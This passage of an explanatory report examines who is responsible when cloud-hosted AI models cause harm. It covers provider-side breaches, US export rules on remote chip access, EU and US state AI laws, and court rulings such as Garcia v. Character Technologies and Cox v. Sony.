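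Snowflake said it had found no evidence that a flaw or breach in its own platform had caused the thefts. Under the usual division, Snowflake was right, since customers are responsible for their passwords under every service model. The losses fell mainly on the affected customers and the people in their records. AT&T, for example, lost several months of call and text records covering nearly all of its mobile customers. In 2025, it agreed to a settlement that included $28 million for this breach. Affected people also sued Snowflake.

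But Snowflake had made multi-factor authentication optional, and until July 2024 it gave administrators no simple way to require it for every user. It then added that control, made multi-factor authentication the default for people using accounts created from October 2024, and began phasing out password-only logins on existing accounts. Although each customer could have protected itself, Snowflake could have protected them all by making these changes a few years earlier, because most of the stolen passwords would then have been useless on their own.

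### When the provider's side fails

In 2023, a hacking group linked to China broke into Microsoft's hosted email service. It had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems use to create the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in 2021. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software also let the group forge passes for business and government accounts.

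The group read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Customers' password policies and firewall settings could not have stopped the forged login tokens, because Microsoft's own systems accepted them.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major incidents, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable. It blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

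The State Department had discovered the intrusion through detailed activity logs that Microsoft sold as a premium feature. Customers without those logs would have struggled to notice the same attack, even though it exploited Microsoft's mistake. Microsoft later gave these logs to more customers at no extra charge and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The board had no power to fine the company or order compensation, so accepting responsibility didn't commit Microsoft to paying anyone.

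Shared AI platforms have had provider-side flaws too. In 2024, the security firm Wiz reported weaknesses at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP that could have let one customer reach other customers' models or data. In 2024 and 2025, it also found serious flaws in NVIDIA software that many cloud services use to give customers' programs access to AI chips. The companies fixed the problems, and Wiz said its work at Replicate and SAP had compromised no customer data.

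AI platforms are especially exposed to this kind of flaw because they are built to run model files that strangers upload, and those files can contain code. A customer on a managed platform couldn't have fixed the flaw by encrypting its files, choosing strong passwords or checking its own models, because it couldn't patch the layer that separated it from other customers. A company that ran the NVIDIA software on its own virtual machines would have had to install the fix itself.

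### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The breaches involved attacks on customers. Microsoft's dispute over the Israeli military's use of Azure was about what a customer did to other people, which is closer to the problem a dangerous model poses.

In May 2025, after protests by employees and others, Microsoft said internal and external reviews had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. The company had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. It also said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

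In August, *The Guardian* and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure in Europe. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September, Smith said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry, citing its rule against mass surveillance of civilians.

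Microsoft said it reached this decision without reading the customer's content. It used its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. Smith thanked *The Guardian* for reporting based partly on sources whose information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft was probably right that it couldn't listen to the recordings. But they were stored on its own cloud, outside the areas it had said in May that it couldn't see. Once journalists told the company where to look, its business records helped confirm the story.

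Microsoft could suspend its own services, but it couldn't stop another provider from supplying similar ones. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had moved the data within days of the August report and planned to transfer it to AWS.

### A fair match or a shift of blame

On the more favourable reading, providers' contracts assign each duty to the party that controls the relevant part of the system. Capital One set the permissions on its firewall, and AWS could hardly have known which of the bank's programs should be able to read which files. Making the customer pay for a breach gives it a reason to be careful. Capping the provider's liability also keeps prices down. If AWS had to cover the start-up's losses, and thought its model had a 1% chance of causing a $50 million loss, it would need to add about $500,000 to a $1.44 million bill. Customers with harmless models might have to pay more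 too, unless AWS could tell which models were harmless.

Critics could reply that this is an argument for asking customers about their models. An insurer that fears an expensive claim asks questions before it sets a price, but a provider with no liability has less reason to. They could also point out that the provider writes the contract and chooses the default settings. AWS and Snowflake both improved their products after customers suffered large losses, and neither needed to see customers' data to do so. Providers can't always predict which default will matter, but Snowflake's default is hard to excuse because multi-factor authentication was already a common precaution.

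The case for the providers is strongest when the harm comes from what a customer's model can do, because the start-up chooses the data, runs the tests and decides on release, and AWS has no default setting that would make a model trained from scratch safe. If someone instead steals the weights through a flaw in the provider's own layer, the case is at its weakest, because the start-up can't inspect or repair that layer but would still bear almost all of its $20 million loss under AWS's standard terms.

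## Regulations that bind the provider whatever its customer agreed to

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. AWS and the start-up can agree that the start-up is responsible for everything in its account, but the government can still penalise AWS for serving a customer when the law forbids it. As of December 2026, US export controls come closest to making a provider responsible for what its customers train, and they depend mostly on who the customer is. EU, California and New York laws on dangerous models place their duties on the model developer.

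### The May 2025 policy statement

A company needs a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export the most advanced AI chips to China. For years, though, it needed no licence to rent out the same chips through the cloud. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power this way fell outside the export rules. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could therefore rent them in a Malaysian data centre, for example.

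BIS narrowed this freedom in May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) concerns training for companies based in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. It lists three activities that may need a licence:

- **Supplying the chips.** An exporter sends chips to a Malaysian provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train a model for a company in Beijing.
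- **Changing who uses them.** The provider already has the chips and moves them from a film studio's animation work to the Beijing company's training run. Export law treats a change of user or use within a foreign country as a transfer.
- **Helping with the training.** An American engineer, or an American company, provides a service that may assist the training run.

The third activity, support, is the broadest for a cloud company because it doesn't require exporting any chips. An American provider that rents out machines in Virginia exports nothing, but it may still be "supporting" the customer's training, because the export regulations define support to include performing any contract or service that a person knows may assist a prohibited use.

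For a Chinese customer, the three activities need a licence under the statement only if the supplier knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement wouldn't apply if the Beijing company were training a model to translate novels, although other export rules might.

Companies that go ahead without a required licence risk civil or criminal penalties. BIS can also restrict a foreign provider's access to American goods by putting it on the Entity List, even if it broke no rule. That is a serious threat to a provider that depends on American chips. *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, from the law firm Hughes Hubbard, identifies operators of foreign data centres with Chinese clients as the main audience for the warning.

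The fines can far exceed what a provider would owe its customer under a standard contract. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a settlement of about $252 million with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. That was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions.

### What a provider "knows"

Under the export regulations, a company knows something if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

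The software company Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design tools to a customer that turned out to be an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was and knew of circumstances that should have made it look further. Cadence admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

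The export regulations call such warning signs red flags. Their general list includes a buyer with little business background, one that won't explain what a product is for, and one that offers cash for something normally bought on credit. Alongside the policy statement, BIS published further guidance for AI chips, with red flags that include a customer that began buying advanced chips only after the controls of October 2022, and a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling for the servers it has ordered.

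Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Advanced Computing* lists some of the checks the same guidance recommends, including a statement from the data centre confirming that the end user may operate there. The guidance also advises suppliers to look more closely at any data centre able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers, since it could sell a large amount of model training to countries of concern.

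If there are no red flags, an exporter can generally rely on what its customer says. Once one appears, the exporter has to investigate. BIS forbids refusing to look, which it calls "self-blinding." Its general guidance gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff not to let customers discuss how they will use a product.

This limits providers' argument that they can't see into their customers' training runs. A provider doesn't have to read a customer's data to notice that a six-month-old company with no website wants 5,000 chips and won't name its owner. A contract in which the customer promises to obey export law also wouldn't protect a provider that had good reason to disbelieve the promise. Selling confidential computing to everyone for ordinary security reasons is probably not self-blinding, but steering a suspicious-looking customer towards it might be.

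The statement interprets older export rules, which give it legal force. Neither the statement nor the guidance issued with it is a regulation, but Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* argues that they set new standards for what a company should know and how thoroughly it should check.

### Why a dangerous capability isn't the trigger

Those older rules are called catch-all controls. Most export rules apply to listed goods, but a catch-all control applies to almost any American item or service if the supplier knows it will help with a listed end use. These end uses include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and military intelligence. They don't include training a model that could help a criminal attack a hospital, and a policy statement probably couldn't have added that use.

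The test in the statement therefore depends little on a model's capability. A mediocre model that sorts satellite photographs for a Chinese intelligence agency would meet it. The start-up's model for finding software flaws would fall outside it, even if the model could break into a bank's computers, because an American company is training it for commercial customers. Even if an intelligence agency in Beijing later downloaded the published weights, the provider wouldn't have known about that use when it rented out the machines.

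The orders that led Anthropic to shut down models in June 2026 concerned what a model could do. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the government used export controls to impose them. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. Because the government directed the controls at the developer of a finished model, they are a precedent for using export law against a dangerous capability, but not for requiring a cloud company to look for one.

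### The AI Diffusion Rule

For a few months in 2025, American export law seemed likely to focus more on the model itself. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule divided the world into three tiers, and would have exempted the closest allies from licensing, favoured approval for most other countries, and presumed refusal for China and similar destinations. It also created the first export control on model weights, for unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

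Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before then, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because an announcement can't repeal a regulation. Commerce drafted a new chip rule, then withdrew the draft in March 2026.

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ruled on the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Commerce argued that it had only begun a process and described how it would use its discretion. GAO accepted this argument for the planned rescission, which wasn't final, but rejected it for the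 refusal to enforce, because that decision was definite, applied to everyone, and had in practice suspended the AI Diffusion Rule's licensing and reporting duties. The announcement was therefore a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress, and the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

The decision didn't lead to enforcement of the rule, and a new regulation formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. For 18 months, a cloud company's lawyers had to advise on a rule that was still law but that the government had promised not to enforce. The rescission also removed the control on model weights, so the US has no standing export control that covers weights based on the size of the training run.

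### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The regulation that ended the AI Diffusion Rule also put direct limits on renting out chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been moving towards such limits for some time. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made some chip sales to China conditional on the recipient screening its users to keep out unauthorised remote ones. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that a licence is needed to export chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a nearby data centre.

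*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Of these two activities, only diverting the chips was clearly illegal until November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries, which include China. The rule counts a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS decides applications case by case, and requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns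 their customers.

The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has. If a Malaysian provider with only European customers later takes on a large Chinese one, the provider itself needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements "contestable".

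A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For a chip like the start-up's, which performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

**1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP per chip**

**12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips**

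The start-up's 1,000 chips would therefore exceed the limit if it had a Chinese parent and rented them in Malaysia. Splitting the order between two buildings might not avoid the limit, because the rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres that share work over a network. In a year at 40% utilisation, 750 such chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. That would be a sizeable training run, but only about a tenth of the 10^26 FLOPs at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

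Unlike the 2025 statement, the new rule doesn't depend on what the customer intends to do with the model. BIS justifies the rule by citing dangers such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but it uses the customer's nationality and the number of chips as proxies for danger. A provider therefore needs a licence to rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese company training a model to translate novels, but not to rent the same chips to an American company training one to attack networks. The provider can check both nationality and chip count without opening a customer's files.

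The one exception based on what the computing is for covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. These don't need a licence. To rely on this exception, a provider has to know that 5,000 chips are being used to choose videos and not to train a chatbot. Recommender systems also need training, so power readings alone might not distinguish the two uses, and the provider would probably need a declaration from the customer and some way of checking it.

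The rule handles providers that rent from each other better than the responsibility matrices do. It covers computing supplied "directly or indirectly", and Morrison Foerster notes that it applies whether or not the company holding the chips was part of the original sale. A large provider that leases servers to a small cloud company therefore has a reason to find out who the small company's customers are.

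It also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the required reports are made. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor, but the restriction on serving Chinese customers would still apply to both.

### Bills on remote access

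The November rule appears to leave at least one gap. It regulates exports and transfers, but a data centre in Virginia that bought its chips in the United States and rents them to a Chinese company has not exported anything. The catch-all controls on support would apply only if the provider knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* likewise concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud computing but does not end it entirely.

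A bill from Representative Michael Lawler would fill this gap by extending export controls to remote access itself. The House has passed it, but the Senate hasn't. According to Tang, senators have their own proposals, including one that would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China. BIS's rule could weaken the case for Lawler's bill, since it already covers the foreign data centres that worried Congress most. But a future administration could withdraw the rule much more easily than it could repeal a statute.

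IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a milder bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce. A provider worried about breaking a promise of confidentiality might welcome this, but the bill would do little about a provider that preferred not to report a valuable customer. It is also much weaker than Commerce's 2024 proposal to make providers identify their foreign customers.

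All these bills are about foreign adversaries. None would require a provider to ask an American start-up whether its model could help criminals.

### Model developers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does regulate models partly because they are dangerous. Confusingly, it uses "provider" to mean the model developer, which is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that only rents out the machines has no role of its own in the Act.

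The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 FLOPs, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities.

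The start-up's run of at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOPs is below the presumption's threshold. If its model were general-purpose and unusually good at hacking, the Commission could still designate it, and the start-up would have to do the testing. Its cloud provider would have no new duty under the Act.

A cloud company takes on these duties when it acts as a developer, which can happen in several ways:

- It trains a general-purpose model and sells it in the EU, as Amazon does with Nova and Google with Gemini.
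- It pays another company to develop a model and markets the result under its own name.
- It modifies someone else's model heavily. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the usual threshold at a third of the computing used for the original training, the same fraction that Microsoft uses in its internal policy.
- It builds a product on a model whose developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, and then sells that product there.

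According to the guidelines, however, a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository keeps the duties. The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic remains responsible under the Act for Claude when it is hosted on Bedrock.

Hosted fine-tuning is harder to classify, because the cloud company performs the computation. The customer is probably having the model developed, at least if it puts the result on the market under its own name. But few customers will use a third of the computing that trained the original model. Even if the start-up spent its entire 30 days fine-tuning a systemic-risk model, it would stay below 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, the threshold the guidelines use when the original model's training compute is unknown.

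The Act may affect cloud companies indirectly. The developer of a systemic-risk model must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, but a developer that rents machines can't guard the building itself. It will need evidence and promises from its provider, which the Act leaves the two companies to negotiate. A separate article addresses suppliers more directly by requiring the maker of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with suppliers of the tools and services built into the system. The agreement must give the maker the information and technical access it needs to comply. The provider of a managed training service might count as such a supplier, though a company that only rents out machines seems less likely to.

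The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the rules for the main group of high-risk systems to December 2027 but doesn't shift any of the general-purpose duties from developers to cloud companies.

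### EU rules for the cloud's own security

The EU regulates cloud companies' own security much more directly. The NIS2 directive, which member states apply through national laws, covers cloud and data-centre companies. They must manage their security risks, including those from their suppliers, and their senior managers must approve and oversee the measures. After a significant incident, a company must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally deliver a final report within a month. For the largest companies, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

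These duties cover much of what the shared-responsibility model calls security "of" the cloud, but an authority can enforce them. If a thief used a flaw in the virtualisation layer to steal the start-up's weights, the provider might have to report the theft and explain its precautions to a regulator. The contract's cap on the provider's liability to the start-up wouldn't affect those duties.

If the start-up's own customers used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital might have an incident to report under NIS2, but the provider probably wouldn't. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, and the provider's machines would have worked normally.

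The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, protects banks, insurers and other financial firms from failures at their technology suppliers. It prescribes terms for their cloud contracts, including rights of access and audit for important functions, so a provider can't simply offer a bank its standard agreement. It also lets EU financial supervisors oversee the suppliers they consider critical. In November 2025 they named 19, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and impose daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover if they don't cooperate.

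DORA is the clearest example of public law overriding a private division of duties. A bank that uses a cloud provider remains fully responsible for its own compliance, and both companies answer to supervisors for the same service. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "shared responsibility" than AWS's model is. The law could use the same structure for training runs, but DORA is meant to keep the bank's systems working, so it would apply equally to a bank's harmless fraud detector and to a model with a dangerous capability.

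### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish their plans for addressing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with certain weapons or cyberattacks.

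SB 53 places no duty on a company for renting out computing. The phrase "initiated the training" more naturally describes the customer who ordered a run than the provider that starts the job on the customer's instructions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could be frontier developers because of their own models. The start-up's run was far too small for the law to apply. The law mentions cloud computing only in its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which creates no safety duty. California's legislature passed requirements for computing providers in an earlier bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

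New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be closer to California's SB 53, and it now also focuses on large frontier developers. They will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California normally requires. Like SB 53, the Act places no duty on a company for supplying the computers that developers use.

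The position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Rule | What triggers it | Duty on the computing provider | Does the danger of the customer's model matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US catch-all controls, as BIS read them in May 2025 | Knowing that a model trained for a party from an arms-embargoed country or Macau will serve mass-destruction weapons or military intelligence | Get a licence or refuse the work | Only its intended use |
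| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies from those places | Check customers' ownership and get a licence | No, apart from the exception for recommender systems |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded | None | No longer relevant |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Putting a model on the EU market | None for renting out machines | Yes, but the developer has the duties |
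| EU NIS2 directive | Providing cloud services in the EU | Secure its own systems and report incidents | No |
| EU DORA | Serving financial firms | Accept certain contract terms; critical suppliers also face supervision | No |
| California SB 53 | Training with more than 10^26 operations | None for renting out machines | Yes, but the developer has the duties |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developing frontier models on a large scale | None for renting out machines | Yes, but the developer has the duties |

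## Whether courts can hold a provider liable for a customer's model

Fines under these regulations go to governments. If criminals used the start-up's model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to sue to recover its losses. The contract between the start-up and its provider can't stop the hospital from suing either company. It only affects which of the two ultimately pays.

The start-up is the obvious company to sue, but it may not be able to pay. Character.AI, a chatbot company that several bereaved families had sued, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million and an opening offer of $20 million. A large cloud provider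 can pay almost any judgment, so an injured person's lawyer has good reason to look for a claim against it.

In the United States, four kinds of claim seem most plausible:

- **Negligence.** The provider owed the injured person a duty of reasonable care, and its failure to take that care caused the harm. It needn't have known of the danger if a reasonable company would have. But courts generally don't require one party to control another's behaviour unless a special relationship exists.
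- **Product liability for a component.** The provider supplied a defective part that caused the harm, or took a substantial part in building a component into a product and so made the product defective. Under strict liability, the provider can be liable even if it didn't know of the defect.
- **Aiding and abetting.** The customer committed a legal wrong, and the provider knew of it and gave substantial assistance.
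- **Contributory copyright infringement.** The provider intended customers to use its service to infringe copyright.

Copyright is federal law, but the other three claims usually come from state law, so a provider's liability for them may differ between Florida and California.

### The limit set by Twitter v. Taamneh

An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a US law that makes those who aid and abet terrorism liable. They argued that the companies knew Islamic State was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it.

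The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* on 18 May 2023. Islamic State had used the platforms on the same terms as everyone else, and the victim's relatives hadn't linked the companies' services closely enough to the Istanbul attack. The Court also found no duty requiring the companies to cut off customers they discovered were using the service for illegal ends.

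The Court said that a company might still be liable for aiding and abetting an attack if it provided routine services in an unusual way or sold a terrorist group something especially dangerous. It compared this to an older case in which a drug distributor mailed far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation. An order for 1,000 AI chips is unremarkable for an AI developer, so it doesn't much resemble the morphine sales.

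*Taamneh* interpreted a federal statute, so state courts don't have to follow it when they apply their own law, but it has been influential. In June 2025, the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to reject Mexico's claim that Smith & Wesson and other gun companies had aided illegal sales to traffickers.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the fullest ruling on a cloud provider's liability for a customer's model. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide, having spent months talking to Character.AI's chatbots. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

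Google had several ties to the company. According to Garcia's complaint, the founders had developed a language model called LaMDA as Google engineers. Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The founders left in November 2021 to start the company. In May 2023, Google Cloud began supplying it with AI chips, and Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired the founders.

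On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she decided only that Garcia's claims against Google were plausible enough to continue.

On the component claim, Google argued that the app contained no Google part. The judge agreed that Garcia would have no claim if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and the judge treated that contribution as the component. The cloud services mattered to the next question, whether Google had substantially participated in building that component into the app. Garcia alleged that the product couldn't have existed without Google's chips, and the judge counted this as considerable involvement.

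That step is questionable. The app couldn't have existed without electricity either, but that doesn't mean the power company helped design it. The judge cited an earlier case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats with Saturn, the car maker, but still hadn't substantially participated in putting them into the cars.

To claim aiding and abetting, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing. The judge inferred this from Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA. The judge considered Google's assistance substantial because its AI computing, unlike Twitter's accounts, was available only to sophisticated customers, and Google had tailored it to Character Technologies' needs. The judge also noted how much Google had allegedly helped, for how long, and how close the two companies were.

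| What Garcia had to allege | Support from the cloud services | Support from Google's other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Google supplied a component | None | Technology that Google contributed to the design |
| Google took a substantial part in building it in | Chips and infrastructure that the product needed | None that the judge relied on |
| Google knew the product was defective | None | Internal research on LaMDA |
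| Google gave substantial assistance | Computing fitted to the customer's needs | The close relationship between the companies |

On this reasoning, the cloud services alone wouldn't have supported either claim. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, described the ruling as making Google potentially liable for "supplying the digital infrastructure", but his description leaves out the technology that Google allegedly contributed. Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

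The ruling still hurts providers in one respect, since they want courts to treat AI computing as a routine service and this judge didn't. A provider that negotiates a special contract for a large cluster would struggle to distinguish its position from Google's on this point. The start-up's provider, which rents out standard machines, could do so more easily.

The inference about Google's knowledge is weaker. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge couldn't consider evidence of what Google had done to fix the problem after 2021, or of what Character Technologies had changed. Google might have known that LaMDA was risky without knowing that another company's later product was defective.

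Garcia's negligence claim against Google also went forward, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). But in discussing Google's role, the judge addressed component liability and aiding and abetting, not whether a cloud provider owes a duty of care to strangers.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Google and both founders, and that the defendants had settled four other cases. The 2025 ruling doesn't bind other courts, though other plaintiffs can cite it.

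### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying subscribers' connections used to share music illegally. Sony pointed out that during the claim period Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury sided with Sony and awarded $1 billion.

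On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) reversed the decision against Cox. A provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it promoted its software as a tool for copying music.
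- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's own Betamax video recorder passed this test in 1984 because people could lawfully use it to record a television programme and watch it later.

Cox had done neither. It knew that particular subscribers were infringing and kept serving them, but the Court held that knowledge and insufficient action weren't enough to make it liable.

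This was a large change, because for more than 50 years the appeals courts had held a company liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). All nine justices agreed that Cox wasn't liable, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would have kept a narrower form of the old test. Their opinion drew on the law of aiding and abetting, including *Taamneh*, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*.

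The Court did not change vicarious liability, a separate copyright rule that applies to a company that has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and profits directly from it, even if the company doesn't know about it. An appeals court had already cleared Cox on this claim because Cox didn't profit from the infringement itself. A provider that charges by the chip-hour could make much the same argument, since it earns the same from lawful and unlawful training. That argument would be harder to make for a provider that takes a share of the developer's revenue.

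### Microsoft and OpenAI's training

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a New York federal court in December 2023. Its complaint alleged that Microsoft had built and operated a supercomputer specially for OpenAI, and that the companies used it to copy millions of Times articles while training the GPT models. The newspaper accused Microsoft of direct and vicarious copyright infringement, and of contributing to OpenAI's infringement.

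Judge Sidney Stein's best-known ruling on contributory infringement concerned what finished models produced, not who supplied the machines that trained them. In an order of 26 March 2025, Stein refused to dismiss contributory claims over infringement by chatbot users, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025). The judge's later opinion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), relied on examples of infringing replies and on widely publicised reports that users were infringing.

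*Cox* then undermined those claims. The Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI and asked to bring a new one against Microsoft, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. In August 2026, Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft. The newspapers hadn't shown good cause for changing their complaints, according to the same blog's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The ruling was procedural, so it didn't decide whether supplying a supercomputer can make a provider liable for the copying done on it. The combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance, a non-profit for writers.

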